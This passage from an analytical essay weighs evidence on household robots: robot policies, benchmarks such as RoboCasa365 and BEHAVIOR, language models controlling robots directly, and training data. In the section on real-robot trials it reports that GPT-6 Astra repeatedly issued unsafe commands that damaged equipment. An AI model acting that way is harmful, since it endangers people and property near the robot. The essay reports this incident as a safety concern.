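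One remedy is to include mistakes in the training data. Black and colleagues first trained π0 on a broad collection that contained errors and recoveries, then on cleaner recordings of particular tasks. They reason that the model needs the first set to learn to recover from mistakes and the second to learn to work efficiently. Another remedy is to let the policy work under supervision, which requires a person to stand by and take over when it goes wrong. The recorded corrections then show what to do in the situations that this particular policy gets into.

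Reinforcement learning can replace much of that labour with practice by the robot. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) trained Physical Intelligence's later model π0.5 to copy one demonstration of each new task. They then froze the model and added a small network that edits its movements. A second network, the critic, learned to estimate which movements lead to success.

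A real two-armed robot trained only to copy demonstrations put two blocks in the right containers in 40% of attempts, and put a knife and a donut on a plate in 27%. After about six hours of practice, its success rates rose to 67% and 80%. Each figure comes from only 15 attempts. The improvement on the plate task, from 4 successes to 12, probably isn't luck, but the improvement on the blocks, from 6 to 10, could easily be.

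In their simulated tests, copying one demonstration gave an average success rate of 33.5% on ten longer tasks. Training the policy further on its own successful attempts raised that only to 39.0%, whereas the critic and the editing network raised it to 91.2%. At one critical moment the researchers examined, the movement that worked was far from anything the copying policy was likely to produce. Practice can therefore help a policy find movements the demonstrations never contained, which is encouraging for the premise that reliability will follow.

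The skills were narrow, though. When the researchers swapped the starting positions of two objects, average success on the five tasks they tested fell from 88.7% to zero, although changing an object's colour or rewording the instruction did little harm. A person who has learned to put the cheese and then the butter in a basket can still do it when the two have swapped places. Gradually widening the range of starting positions during practice made the policy more robust to moved objects without further demonstrations, so more varied practice may fix part of this weakness.

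### New homes, new tasks, new bodies

In 2025 Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data, and the model tidied kitchens and bedrooms. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) credits π0.5 and similar models with meaningful generalisation to new objects, environments and tasks.

Without a demonstration, π0.5 scored zero on all ten of the longer simulated tasks that Kowshik and colleagues used. Simulated images differ from the real ones that make up most of a robot's training, so this score may understate its ability. One demonstration helped π0.5 far more than it helped a policy built on ordinary image features, which had any success on only three of the ten tasks. A policy that received the exact state of the simulated scene, but had no robot pretraining, never succeeded. So π0.5's earlier training had taught it something useful about acting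 as well as seeing, even for tasks it couldn't do without a demonstration.

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) present a successor with what they call "emergent capabilities". The claims that matter most for housework are that it combines familiar skills to do tasks nobody demonstrated and that it transfers skills from one robot body to another.

If the first claim holds widely, developers won't have to record every chore, because a robot that can open a drawer and pick up a spoon could put spoons away without being shown how. If the second holds, a company could reuse its recordings when it changes its robot. This is difficult because the same joint angles put a long arm's hand in a different place from a short arm's.

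The published results make it hard to base a forecast on these claims. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) compares what the main robotics companies disclose. It finds that Physical Intelligence charts π0.7 task by task against specialist models trained with reinforcement learning, but does not state the values. Such a comparison shows how much performance is lost by using a generalist instead of specialists, but not how often the robot finishes the job.

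### Gemini Robotics 2

Google DeepMind has published more absolute figures than its competitors. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a VLA that controls an entire humanoid. The company's earlier models controlled only the upper body, for work at a table. In one demonstration the humanoid Apollo 2 walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on the bottom shelf.

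Utomo reproduces the company's success rates, and humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists matching figures for the humanoid. A single trained model achieved all of these rates.

| Robot and hand | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
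| Apollo 2, five-fingered SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a bin bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Sort varied tools into a kit | 78.9% |
| | General pick and place | 74.2% |

The percentages come without trial counts, but all five SharpaWave figures are multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 attempts per task. If that guess is right, the robot unscrewed the bulb 23 times and screwed it in 9 times, a difference far too large to be chance. The other four hand tasks, including screwing in the bulb, would have between 8 and 11 successes each, which is too close to rank them reliably. With 25 attempts, the true success rate for screwing in a bulb could be from about 18% to 57%.

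Utomo thinks the two bulb results differ because unscrewing tolerates imprecise movement, while screwing in requires the robot to keep the thread aligned as it turns. That seems right, and it is a reason not to judge a robot by the name of a chore. "Changing a light bulb" includes both steps, and a robot would look more capable in a video of the easier one.

Google DeepMind also tested its planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, with different executors. According to Utomo, the planner scored 60.0% when it directed the real robot policy and 74.0% when it directed a human teleoperator. Having a person control the movements removed only about a third of the shortfall from 100%. Much of the rest seems to have come from the planner's instructions, or from tasks that were difficult even for a teleoperator, whereas Sharrock and colleagues inferred from older robots that the executor was the main bottleneck.

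The company has also made progress on adapting its models to different robot bodies. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced Motion Transfer, which helps one model learn from the recordings of different robots. Parada reports that the smaller model in the 2026 release, which runs on the robot itself, can be adapted to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. According to Google DeepMind (2026), that model also learned faster and reached a higher final success rate than its predecessor on robots included only in the last stage of training. Collecting 200 examples is little work for a manufacturer, but the model still needs them to adapt to a new robot.

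A newer version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, came out on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes it as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety. On its product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind claims "human-level dexterity" with hands that have 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), such as the SharpaWave hand. In July the company still described that level as a goal. The page gives no success rates, so it is unclear whether the 36% success rate for screwing in a bulb has risen to 50% or 95%. Either would be progress, but only 95% would come close to what "human-level" suggests.

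### Three hundred and sixty-five kitchen tasks

Companies choose their own tests, which makes their results hard to compare. RoboCasa365 tests every policy on the same simulated chores. Of its 365 tasks, 65 need a single skill, such as opening a drawer, and 300 need a sequence of skills. Its 2,500 training kitchens combine 50 floor plans from real American homes with 50 styles of fittings and appliances.

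Nasiriany and colleagues trained four existing policies on 300 of the tasks, with 100 human demonstrations per task. They tested the policies on selected single skills, on sequences of skills from the training data, and on sequences not in the training data.

| Policy | Single skills | Sequences in training | New sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 (Nvidia) | 43.0% | 9.6% | 4.4% |
| π0.5 | 39.6% | 7.1% | 1.2% |
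| π0 | 36.3% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Diffusion Policy | 15.7% | 0.2% | 1.25% |

These scores are low, especially since the tests took place in the training kitchens and only the tasks in the last column were new. The first three policies are VLAs, and they did much better on single skills than Diffusion Policy, which lacks their pretraining. The researchers caution that the ranking depends on details such as how much computing power each policy received, so the gap between GR00T and π0.5 is weak evidence that either is better.

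*X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the robot maker X Square Robot, found a similar but milder problem. The best of four policies succeeded in 53.9% of attempts under familiar conditions and 34.3% under new ones. The company matched its simulator closely to its hardware, and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.84 with scores on real robots, so the drop is less likely to be a quirk of simulation.

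Kowshik and colleagues tried five training methods on the RoboCasa365 task of putting a cup and a bowl in the dishwasher and closing it, and every method scored 0% across three training runs. This is weak evidence that robots can't load dishwashers, because each method had only one demonstration to learn from. The five scores also aren't independent, since four of the methods were ways of improving the policy that the fifth, plain copying, had produced. That policy never succeeded, so the other four could learn almost nothing from a reward given only on success.

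The best method in the study averaged 89.3% on the three RoboCasa tasks other than the dishwasher. Including the dishwasher would lower the average to 67%. Figure has released a video of its Helix 02 model working at a dishwasher for four minutes but, as Utomo points out, gave no success rate. Neither result shows how a policy trained on several hundred dishwasher demonstrations would do in a stranger's kitchen.

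### Broad skills or isolated ones

Optimists can point to how much changed in under two years. In late 2024, π0 needed further training for its most complex tasks. By the summer of 2026, a single Google DeepMind model controlled both a humanoid's legs and fingers and a pair of industrial arms, and other researchers had taught π0.5 new tasks from one demonstration and an afternoon's practice. On this view, the poor scores reflect an early stage of fast progress, as they did for language models.

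RoboCasa365 only partly supports the sceptical view that robots have good short skills that fail when a chore combines them. Success fell sharply on longer tasks, but the short skills weren't good to begin with. At a 43% success rate each, three independent skills in a row would all succeed about 8% of the time, close to the best policy's result on familiar sequences. Better short skills might therefore greatly improve performance on long chores without any new ability to chain them.

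There is also evidence that robots can learn long chores. Black and colleagues trained π0 to fetch laundry from a dryer, carry it to a table in a hamper and fold each item, and some of its tasks lasted tens of minutes. For each of the hardest chores, they used a large set of carefully recorded demonstrations. The robots have trouble with long chores that lack such recordings, and a home has many of these.

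That favours the optimists on what robots will be able to do once a company works on a particular chore, and the sceptics on how much housework this will cover soon. The 4.4% on new sequences is the most relevant number, but it comes from 2025 models. Running π0.7 and Gemini Robotics 2.5 on the same tasks would test whether skill is broadening much better than another set of demonstrations would. A score of 40% would make the near date considerably more plausible, while one below 10% would suggest that each new chore still needs its own recordings.

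## Language models that control robots directly

In direct control, a general language model looks at the robot's camera images and chooses where the hands should go next, with no trained robot policy in between. In principle, this needs no recordings of any chore. If it worked well, a robot could attempt any chore someone could describe, and robots would improve with each new language model.

Until recently, language models could hardly control robots directly. In an early attempt, GPT-4 traced paths for a robot's hand but relied on separate software to find the objects. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Claude Plays Robotics*, which tested frontier models on a simulated benchmark called LIBERO-40. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that those models made growing progress on parts of the tasks but fully completed at most 5.5% of them. OpenAI released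 GPT-6 Astra in September, and its results on robots are the strongest recent evidence that AI could soon match human competence at everyday tasks.

### One turn of the loop

Zhang and colleagues connected Astra to a simulated robot with two arms. Each turn works like this:

1. Three cameras, one on the head and one on each wrist, take a picture. The model receives the pictures, the instruction, the position and angle of each hand, how far each gripper is open, and the number of steps left.
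2. The model names a target. It might ask for the right hand to move to a point 10 centimetres above the table, with the gripper open. Anything it doesn't mention stays where it is. Its only other option is to give up.
3. Ordinary software, with nothing learned in it, works out which joint angles would put the hand there. This calculation, called inverse kinematics, is pure geometry. If the arm can't reach the target, the model gets an error message and the robot stays still.
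4. If the arm can reach it, the software plans a path and sends joint commands 25 times a second until the movement is over.
5. The cameras take new pictures. The model receives them along with a note of how far the hand ended up from the target, and chooses again.

Astra has up to 100 turns per attempt, and it took between 14 and 19 to pick up a pair of scissors in the runs that Zhang and colleagues describe. In one of these runs, they had reversed the robot's coordinates. Astra confused forwards and backwards, then used the wrist camera images to correct the mistake over the next few turns. After closing the gripper, it lifted the scissors a few millimetres to check its hold before lifting them fully. The reversed limits in its instructions may have helped it detect the change, and it succeeded in only four of eight such attempts. With all the camera images upside down, it succeeded in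 all eight attempts.

So the model can notice an error and change its plan, which the models in Butter-Bench often failed to do. But it can do so only between movements.

### RoboDojo: ahead on average, far behind on precision

RoboDojo is a simulated benchmark of 42 tabletop tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra and an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, 50 attempts at each task (2,100 per model). Astra's average full-task success rate was 22.48%, higher than all 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard. The best of those policies, DM0.5, scored 19.34%, and π0.5 scored 6.91%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88% with the same software, and DeepSeek-Flash scored 1.92% in a smaller test of 420 attempts.

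The gap between the two OpenAI models is the most encouraging part for a near date, because neither had any training for these tasks as part of the study. It is also only one jump, and it might not repeat. The average hides a very uneven set of results, as full-task success by type of task shows:

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best of the 40 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% |
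| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% |

The leaderboard gives the five types equal weight. Astra ranks first because of the open-ended tasks, which the policies almost always fail. These tasks include stacking blocks in an order described in words and solving an equation with number blocks. If the leaderboard averaged only the other four types, DM0.5 would lead by 23.7% to 20.4%.

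Astra did better than the four strongest policies at some chores and worse at others. It earned 76% partial credit for folding clothes, while the best of the four earned 58%. For putting bottles in a dustbin, Astra earned 35% and the best policy earned 98%. Every system did poorly at making toast, and Astra almost completely failed. Astra never succeeded at inserting tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59% of the time. When building a tower, Astra knocked over the blocks already in place as it reached for the next one.

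The comparison also wasn't equal, because the language models received a description of each task and its scoring, along with general advice on operating the robot. The policies' scores came from the public leaderboard, and nobody reran the policies with the same text. The extra help could explain some of a three-point lead, but not the difference between Astra and GPT-5.5, which both received it.

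More help didn't always improve the results. On 340 matched attempts, Astra succeeded 22.9% of the time without a demonstration, 17.9% after seeing images and hand positions from one successful attempt in a different layout, and 12.9% after reading a text description of such an attempt. The drop with images could be due to chance, but the drop with text is too large for that. Astra may have copied positions that were right only for the other layout, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

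The researchers also tried Astra on real robots but stopped because it repeatedly issued unsafe or physically unreasonable commands, some of which damaged equipment. Of the 33 real-robot trials they kept, one fully succeeded. The sample is too small and selective to give a success rate, but the damage is a safety concern for a machine meant to work near children.

### Four models, one weakness

Testing several models helps show whether the ability to control robots is peculiar to Astra. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from three companies on RoboColiseum, another simulated benchmark. All four used the same control software, which, unlike the RoboDojo set-up, let them measure distances with a simulated, slightly noisy depth camera. The scores are averages over the steps of each task, so a model gets partial credit for completing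 only some steps.

| System | Instructions | Spatial reasoning | General manipulation | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon (policy) | 89.6% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied (policy) | 89.1% | 74.4% | 64.4% | 79.8% | 76.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.6% | 82.5% | 46.7% | 79.3% | 76.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4% | 78.3% | 45.9% | 80.4% | 76.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.5% | 77.7% | 40.0% | 70.4% | 70.9% |
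| DM0.5 (policy) | 84.4% | 61.5% | 63.7% | 73.4% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9% | 69.4% | 38.8% | 73.4% | 66.9% |
| GigaBrain-0.7 (policy) | 81.7% | 47.3% | 63.2% | 68.0% | 65.0% |

Three of the four language models beat every listed policy at following instructions and spatial reasoning. All four did worse than every listed policy at general manipulation, which covers grasping, inserting, pouring and scooping. Argon ran with less reasoning than the others because its responses were too slow, so its lower scores may be a poor measure of the model itself.

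Other models therefore share both Astra's ability and its weakness. All four models scored zero on stacking bowls, mainly because they kept failing to grip the rim until they ran out of steps. They scored between 5% and 20% on clearing a desktop. After reviewing the runs, Huang and colleagues attribute most manipulation failures to a poor understanding of how objects can be held and used. In one case, Astra gripped a pot badly with only the original instruction, but took it by both handles once the instructions explained how. As with the butter deliveries, the model didn't apply knowledge it presumably had.

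The models were slow even on tasks they did well. Huang and colleagues timed Astra on ten of the instruction-following tasks, nearly all of which involve picking up one particular object. It succeeded at nine, but an attempt took 32.5 minutes on average and involved about 17 decisions, or roughly two minutes per decision.

### The BEHAVIOR Challenge

Both benchmarks consist mostly of short tasks at a table. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual contest run by researchers at Stanford University, is much closer to housework. A simulated robot with a wheeled base, a bending torso and two gripper arms has to move around a house and complete whole chores, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. People teleoperating the same robot take about six minutes per chore on average.

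Each task has a list of conditions that must hold at the end, such as the food being cooked and the fridge door being shut. The contest ranks teams by Q-score, which is their partial credit from 0 to 1, averaged across all tasks.

The first BEHAVIOR Challenge, in 2025, had 50 tasks. Its *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025) lists 18 entries. The best scored 0.260 on the held-out test and fully completed 12.4% of its attempts, while four scored zero. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) doubled the number of tasks to 100 and provided 200 human demonstrations of each, totaling 1,950 hours. It also cut the time limit from twice the average human time to 1.5 times.

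The organisers reran the top entries on hidden versions of the tasks, with 20 attempts at each. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, whose team came second, reproduce the official results:

| Place in 2026 | Team | Method, as listed | Partial credit | Full-task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The North Star | Hierarchical physical RSI | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2 | IF1001 | World action model | 0.615 | 41.2% |
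| 3 | Cyber | World action model | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| 4 | Anyverse | A²-MEAS | 0.498 | 32.0% |
| 5 | Autolab | A²-WLA | 0.495 | 30.9% |
| 6 | XYRobot | VLA with RSI | 0.484 | 28.9% |

RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, but readers can learn little from the name about how the winning system works. A Huawei team with the same name as the winner came fourth in 2025 with a score of 0.120.

A world action model predicts the next moments of video as well as the robot's next movements. The hope is that a network that can predict how a cup tips over has learned something useful about handling cups. On the original 50 tasks, the IF1001 system fully completed 38.1% of attempts in the team's own tests, about three times the 2025 winner's rate, despite the shorter time limit. It used no language model as an outside planner. The largest well-documented gain on household chores in the past year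 therefore came from a trained policy, so direct control by language models has to be compared with policies that are still improving.

These policies had been trained on 200 demonstrations of every chore in the test, though. The IF1001 system also needed an input specifying which of the 100 tasks it was doing, so it couldn't simply have been given a new one. Its successes were unreliable too. When He and colleagues took the best result for each attempt from all the versions they had tested, the success rate rose to 79.5%. Most of the chores could be done by some version on some run, but no single version could do them reliably.

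### Astra after practice

The 2025 winners returned with a new version of their policy and finished ninth. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) report in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* that its score on the original 50 tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371. They had trained it for much longer, added demonstrations of the 50 new tasks and fixed several bugs, so the gain can't be attributed to any one change. The new version could still fail completely when a detail changed. The score on cooking bacon fell from 0.757 to zero. In seven of the ten tests, the bacon was on a fridge shelf about 41 centimetres lower than in the demonstrations. The policy also failed the other three tests, so the shelf can't be the whole explanation.

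For 14 of the 100 tasks, the team had Astra control the robot instead. Astra averaged 0.639 on these, compared with 0.108 for the policy. Astra scored a perfect 1.0 on installing smoke detectors, compared with 0.10 for the policy.

Before the tests, Astra practised each task in a long simulator session, using a layout that wasn't part of the test. It broke the task into parts and tried them one at a time. It could save the scene before a difficult step, attempt it, check which conditions it had met, and restore the scene if it failed. After repeated failures, it studied human demonstrations of the same step. When something worked, it wrote down the exact commands and measurements, and at the end it wrote a procedure for the whole task. Its weights never changed, so everything it learned was in the conversation and its notes. Each test began with a fresh copy of both.

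This differs from the single demonstration that didn't help in RoboDojo, because Astra could try things and learn which worked. Some of what it learned carried over to new layouts. In the last two days before the deadline, 8 of 17 first attempts in an unfamiliar layout succeeded.

The comparison favours Astra because of how the team chose the tasks. The team had practised 27 and gave Astra only the 14 where Astra had done better than the policy in trials or the policy had scored close to zero. The score for the whole entry, 0.446 with 27.3% full-task success, comes from the team's own tests, since the organisers didn't rerun the entry. That score includes only 106 of the 140 planned Astra attempts.

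According to He and colleagues, a team from SenseNova tested Astra on all 100 tasks, which avoids this selection. The team gave Astra notes prepared from the demonstrations and let it control the robot throughout. Astra fully completed 37% of the tasks. It had only one attempt at each, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 47%, and it may have been as good as the second-placed policy or clearly worse. SenseNova also ran the test itself. Even so, this result is better evidence for a near date than the 14 selected tasks, because it shows a general model roughly keeping up with specialised policies across a wide range of chores.

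Both systems were slow and expensive. A typical attempt in Larchenko and colleagues' tests took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated events, and cost tens of dollars, compared with about 30 cents for the learned policy. SenseNova's system used more than 70 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and took over 400 minutes per task, including preparation.

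The rules that the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) published in October allowed an entry to take an average of one second for each simulation step. A simulated second has 30 steps, so a robot could run 30 times slower than real time without penalty. The simulation paused while Astra computed its next action, whereas an egg in a real pan would keep frying.

### Sharing the work with a policy

One compromise is to let a fast policy do the routine movements and call on a language model when something goes wrong. Larchenko and colleagues tried this before giving Astra full control. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the camera images once a second, and when the policy got stuck, Astra took over for a limited number of movements. They found no gain they could attribute to the interventions. On one task the combined system scored 0.67 in two runs and the policy alone scored 0.17, but Astra did not intervene in one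 of those two runs. On two tasks that required attaching parts, the combined system scored zero in all eight tests. Astra could help the robot recover, but then it returned control to a policy that couldn't do the precise step.

In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Anyverse Dynamics have a language model diagnose a robot's failure and feed a correction into the policy's network to change the next movement. This raised full-task success from 40.6% to 45.4% on the public versions of the BEHAVIOR tasks.

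On the official hidden tests, the contest entry that used the full method completed 32.0% of its attempts and the entry that used the underlying policy completed 30.9%, a difference small enough to be chance. Both scores were well below the published figures, although the submitted versions may have differed from those in the paper. Harder hidden tests are an unlikely explanation, because the IF1001 system scored almost the same on the public and hidden tests. The researchers may have tuned their systems too closely to the public tests.

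Correcting a robot's movements can still greatly improve its success rate. The same researchers had a real robot make pour-over coffee and studied two steps in which it handled the filter. When the policy simply retried after a failure, it succeeded in 14 of 100 attempts on one step and 8 of 100 on the other. Adding a small network that took account of what had just happened raised those figures to 94 and 82. To recover from a failure, the robot usually needed to move differently as well as try again.

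A language model that is poor at controlling a robot directly may still be useful as a supervisor. He and colleagues describe a system in which GPT-5.5, which almost always failed on RoboDojo, chose between π0.5 and conventional motion planning. The system completed 43.3% of 60 attempts at six BEHAVIOR tasks, but this rate is hard to compare with the others because the tasks were selected.

Videos often don't make clear which system is controlling the robot. The robot maker Galbot has tested Astra both alone and in hybrid systems, and Huang and colleagues note that Galbot's study separates the commands Astra generated from movements supplied by learned policies or whole-body controllers. Zhang and colleagues recorded Astra making a humanoid walk, sit down and pick something up. They don't count this as direct control because the recordings don't show how the robot's own controller carried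 out a command such as "walk".

### What is holding the models back

Optimists can argue that the models understand the physical world well enough, but that slow responses, high prices and clumsy control software hide this. Engineers are good at fixing all three problems.

Larchenko and colleagues' experience supports this. They rebuilt Astra's tools several times in ten days. Astra missed objects by centimetres when it estimated positions from the pictures alone, a problem that disappeared when the tools calculated positions from depth images. Another version let the controller adjust the movement at every step instead of playing a fixed sequence. In their experience, these changes mattered more than the wording of the instructions. They also believe that most of Astra's remaining failures came from too little practice, since the system had worked for only a day or two before the deadline.

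The RoboDojo results have the same ambiguity. Astra had no depth camera there, and it could only specify a point and wait for the hand to reach it. Wiping a surface with steady pressure is hard to express that way, even if a model can work out how to wipe it. When Zhang and colleagues let Astra write a program instead, the program controlled two simulated robot hands at a piano 20 times a second. After 33 tries, Astra's program played "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" slightly more accurately than a controller trained by reinforcement learning. So a slow model can produce fast movements if it works them out in advance. This approach has limits. Astra's program for a Chopin excerpt was still poor after 150 tries, and movements are easier to plan in advance at a piano because the keys are always in the same place.

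RoboColiseum provides some evidence of a deeper problem. Its four models had depth information, details of the gripper's shape and a record of their earlier actions, but were still much worse at manipulation than the policies. A more capable body didn't help Astra either. With two five-fingered hands, each with 20 joints, it never got a stable grip on a bowl, even after Huang and colleagues supplied the positions of the fingers and palm. People find such a grip by feel, and little of that knowledge is written down.

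The BEHAVIOR tests come closest to separating the two explanations. Astra could think for as long as it needed, within a generous limit. Its depth measurements were almost perfect, which is possible only in a simulator, and its hand reached a free target to within a millimetre. It still missed more than a third of the available credit, on tasks that the team had picked partly because Astra did well at them. It had difficulty with pouring and other dynamic movements, and sometimes knocked things over or put them down in slightly the wrong place. Faster and cheaper responses alone would not have fixed these problems.

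More practice might have helped, which suggests the problem is a lack of physical experience that a model can partly acquire. This supports the optimists' case in simulators, where a model can practise easily and without a person present. It supports their case less in homes, because Astra learned by saving the scene before a difficult step and restoring it after each failure, which is impossible in a real kitchen. There, it would have to practise on the real dishes, or practise in a simulated copy and then cope with the copy's errors.

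Better tools and faster models could plausibly be enough for slow jobs that tolerate mistakes, such as sorting laundry or putting away shopping. A household might not mind if the laundry took all night, provided it didn't cost tens of dollars. For pouring, inserting and any task involving a hot pan, the evidence suggests that language models lack the physical skill, and trained policies still do better at much of that work.

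## Whether there will be enough training data

Trained policies are better than language models at pouring and inserting because they have learned from recordings of those movements, which are scarce. The third premise of the argument for a near date is that companies can collect or simulate enough recordings, and that robots will keep improving as the amount of data grows.

Developers of language models had a much easier start than robotics developers. People had spent decades putting text online, and developers could train on nearly all of it, because the text contains the right answer whenever a model guesses the next word. A robot policy has to learn how to move each joint, and almost nobody publishes that data. For example, a recipe may include the step of folding in egg whites, but not how fast to turn your wrist or how hard to grip the spatula, which most cooks couldn't describe. A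 video of the same recipe shows roughly where the hands went, but not how much force they applied.

### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, quantified the shortage in a *Science Robotics* editorial, *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, citing a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence for the conversion from data to time. The figure seems about the right size. At 250 words a minute without a break, a person would read roughly 13 trillion words in 100,000 years.

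The largest robot dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had spent just under a year making. At that pace, he writes, it will take 100,000 years for robots to have as much data as a chatbot.

This conclusion assumes that robots need as many hours of data as language models, that only recordings with a robot's movement commands count, and that the pace of collection will stay the same. Goldberg himself doesn't believe the last assumption, since he goes on to propose ways to speed up collection.

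Collecting 100,000 years of data, or about 877 million hours, would take 10,000 robots about 24 years if each recorded 10 hours a day. One million robots would need about three months. Time is therefore less of an obstacle than money and the number of robots. If a person had to steer every robot and earned $20 an hour, the wages alone would be about $17.5 billion.

The assumption about hours is harder to judge. Goldberg told UC Berkeley News that he thinks robots will need more data than language models because their training is more complex, in an interview that also appears in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). An hour of text may cover a whole war or a branch of algebra, while an hour of towel folding covers perhaps thirty towels, which suggests that robots would need more hours. But a household robot needs to learn only a small part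 of what people do with their hands, whereas a language model has to learn subjects as varied as tax law and Finnish grammar. The robot can also start from a network that already recognises a towel.

People need far fewer hours. An 18-year-old has been alive for about 158,000 hours, less than 0.02% of Goldberg's total. People evolved a better way of learning to move, so we shouldn't expect a machine to learn in as few hours, but the comparison shows that the task doesn't inherently require 877 million.

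The BEHAVIOR Challenge provided about 20 hours of demonstrations per chore. At that rate, 877 million hours would cover about 45 million chores, far more than any household has. But policies trained on those demonstrations still failed more than half the time. One could no longer cook bacon after the bacon was moved to a lower shelf, and more hours of demonstrations with the bacon on the original shelf probably wouldn't have helped much.

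The variety of training data seems to matter more than the total amount. Physical Intelligence tested this by leaving out parts of the training data for π0.5, the model that tidied kitchens in new homes. Only about 400 hours of the data came from the robots used in the test. The rest included recordings from stationary arms in many other homes, recordings from other kinds of robots, and pictures and text from the web. With all the data, π0.5 succeeded 83% of the time on familiar kinds of requests and followed 94% of instructions on requests outside the range of its training. Without the recordings from other homes, those figures fell to 57% and 33%. Leaving out the web data instead made no real difference on familiar requests but lowered the figure for unfamiliar ones to 80%.

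So a robot can do something useful in an unfamiliar kitchen after training on a tiny fraction of Goldberg's total. It is not yet known how much more varied the training data must be for robots to do most things dependably, and this can't be worked out by converting words to hours.

### Steering robots by hand

Teleoperation gives the cleanest data. The robot records its exact joint positions along with the camera images, so the policy learns from the same body it will control. But collecting the data is slow. Goldberg, who compares teleoperation to puppeteering, told UC Berkeley News that eight hours of work yields eight hours of data.

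Collecting enough training data takes a lot of work, even for one chore. Figure's *Helix* said that teaching a robot a new behaviour took either thousands of demonstrations or hours of programming by someone with a PhD, and called both prohibitive for the home. Figure was introducing an alternative, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty, but Physical Intelligence also needed a large set of careful recordings for each of π0's hardest chores.

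AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai, has built a factory for such recordings. According to the Hindustan Times, it opened in 2024, covers 3,000 square metres and contains rooms in which remotely controlled robots practise, including a mock convenience store. A data factory makes collection cheaper and easier to supervise. It does less to make the recordings varied, because the company's own staff arrange the rooms, which lack the disorder of real homes. The recordings also usually contain little information about touch.

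### Recording people instead

A cheaper method is to collect data without a robot. People already clean their kitchens at full speed and with great dexterity, so a company only has to record them.

Asimov, a start-up in San Francisco, pays people to wear sensors through the working day. It also runs a cleaning company. The Hindustan Times reports that customers get their first three hours of cleaning free from a cleaner covered in sensors, and that later visits start at $10 an hour. The prices fit the π0.5 results, since a home the company has already recorded is worth less to it than a new one. Another company, Sunday, has put gloves that capture hand movements into more than 500 households, according to Sacra's *Figure's Home-Data Strategy*. The gloves can measure finger movements that software would otherwise have to estimate from pictures.

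Figure's collection, Index, is far larger. Contributors use a phone app to upload videos of themselves doing chores or other work. When the company announced the project in *Introducing Index*, it had paid contributors $15 million for over 16 million videos, or just under a dollar per video. A thousand hours of Index contained 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that by October 2026 more than 90,000 people were contributing each week, and about 35 minutes of video arrived every second.

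That is roughly 50,000 hours a day, enough to reach Goldberg's total in about 48 years. Figure says it is on a path to 100 times the rate it had at the announcement. At that rate, reaching Goldberg's total would take less than seven months. But these hours are raw uploads. Figure's software removes poor footage and clips that closely resemble earlier ones, and its staff look for contributors who are trying to cheat, so the usable total must be smaller.

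The larger doubt is whether a video of a person can teach a robot. Video doesn't record motor commands or forces, and human hands differ from robot hands. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking or folding laundry, but software can't yet recover precise three-dimensional movements from a flat picture. He doesn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future. Purpose-made video should be easier to use, since a company can ask contributors to keep their hands in view. Figure argues in *Project Go-Big* that a humanoid has an advantage in learning from video of people because it sees and moves much as a person does.

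Physical Intelligence found that this kind of transfer depends on how much robot data a model has already been trained on. When it trained a model on little robot data and then added videos of people, the network represented the two very differently. When it started with much more robot data from other tasks, the representations lined up. If that holds generally, companies will need a lot of varied robot data before human video becomes useful. Figure has tried the opposite order, starting with human video.

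### Thirty unfamiliar homes

On 17 September 2026 Figure published results for Helix 2.5, a model that controls its Figure 03 humanoid robot. Earlier versions had needed recordings from the places where the robot would work. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that for Helix 2.5 the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and done no training in them.

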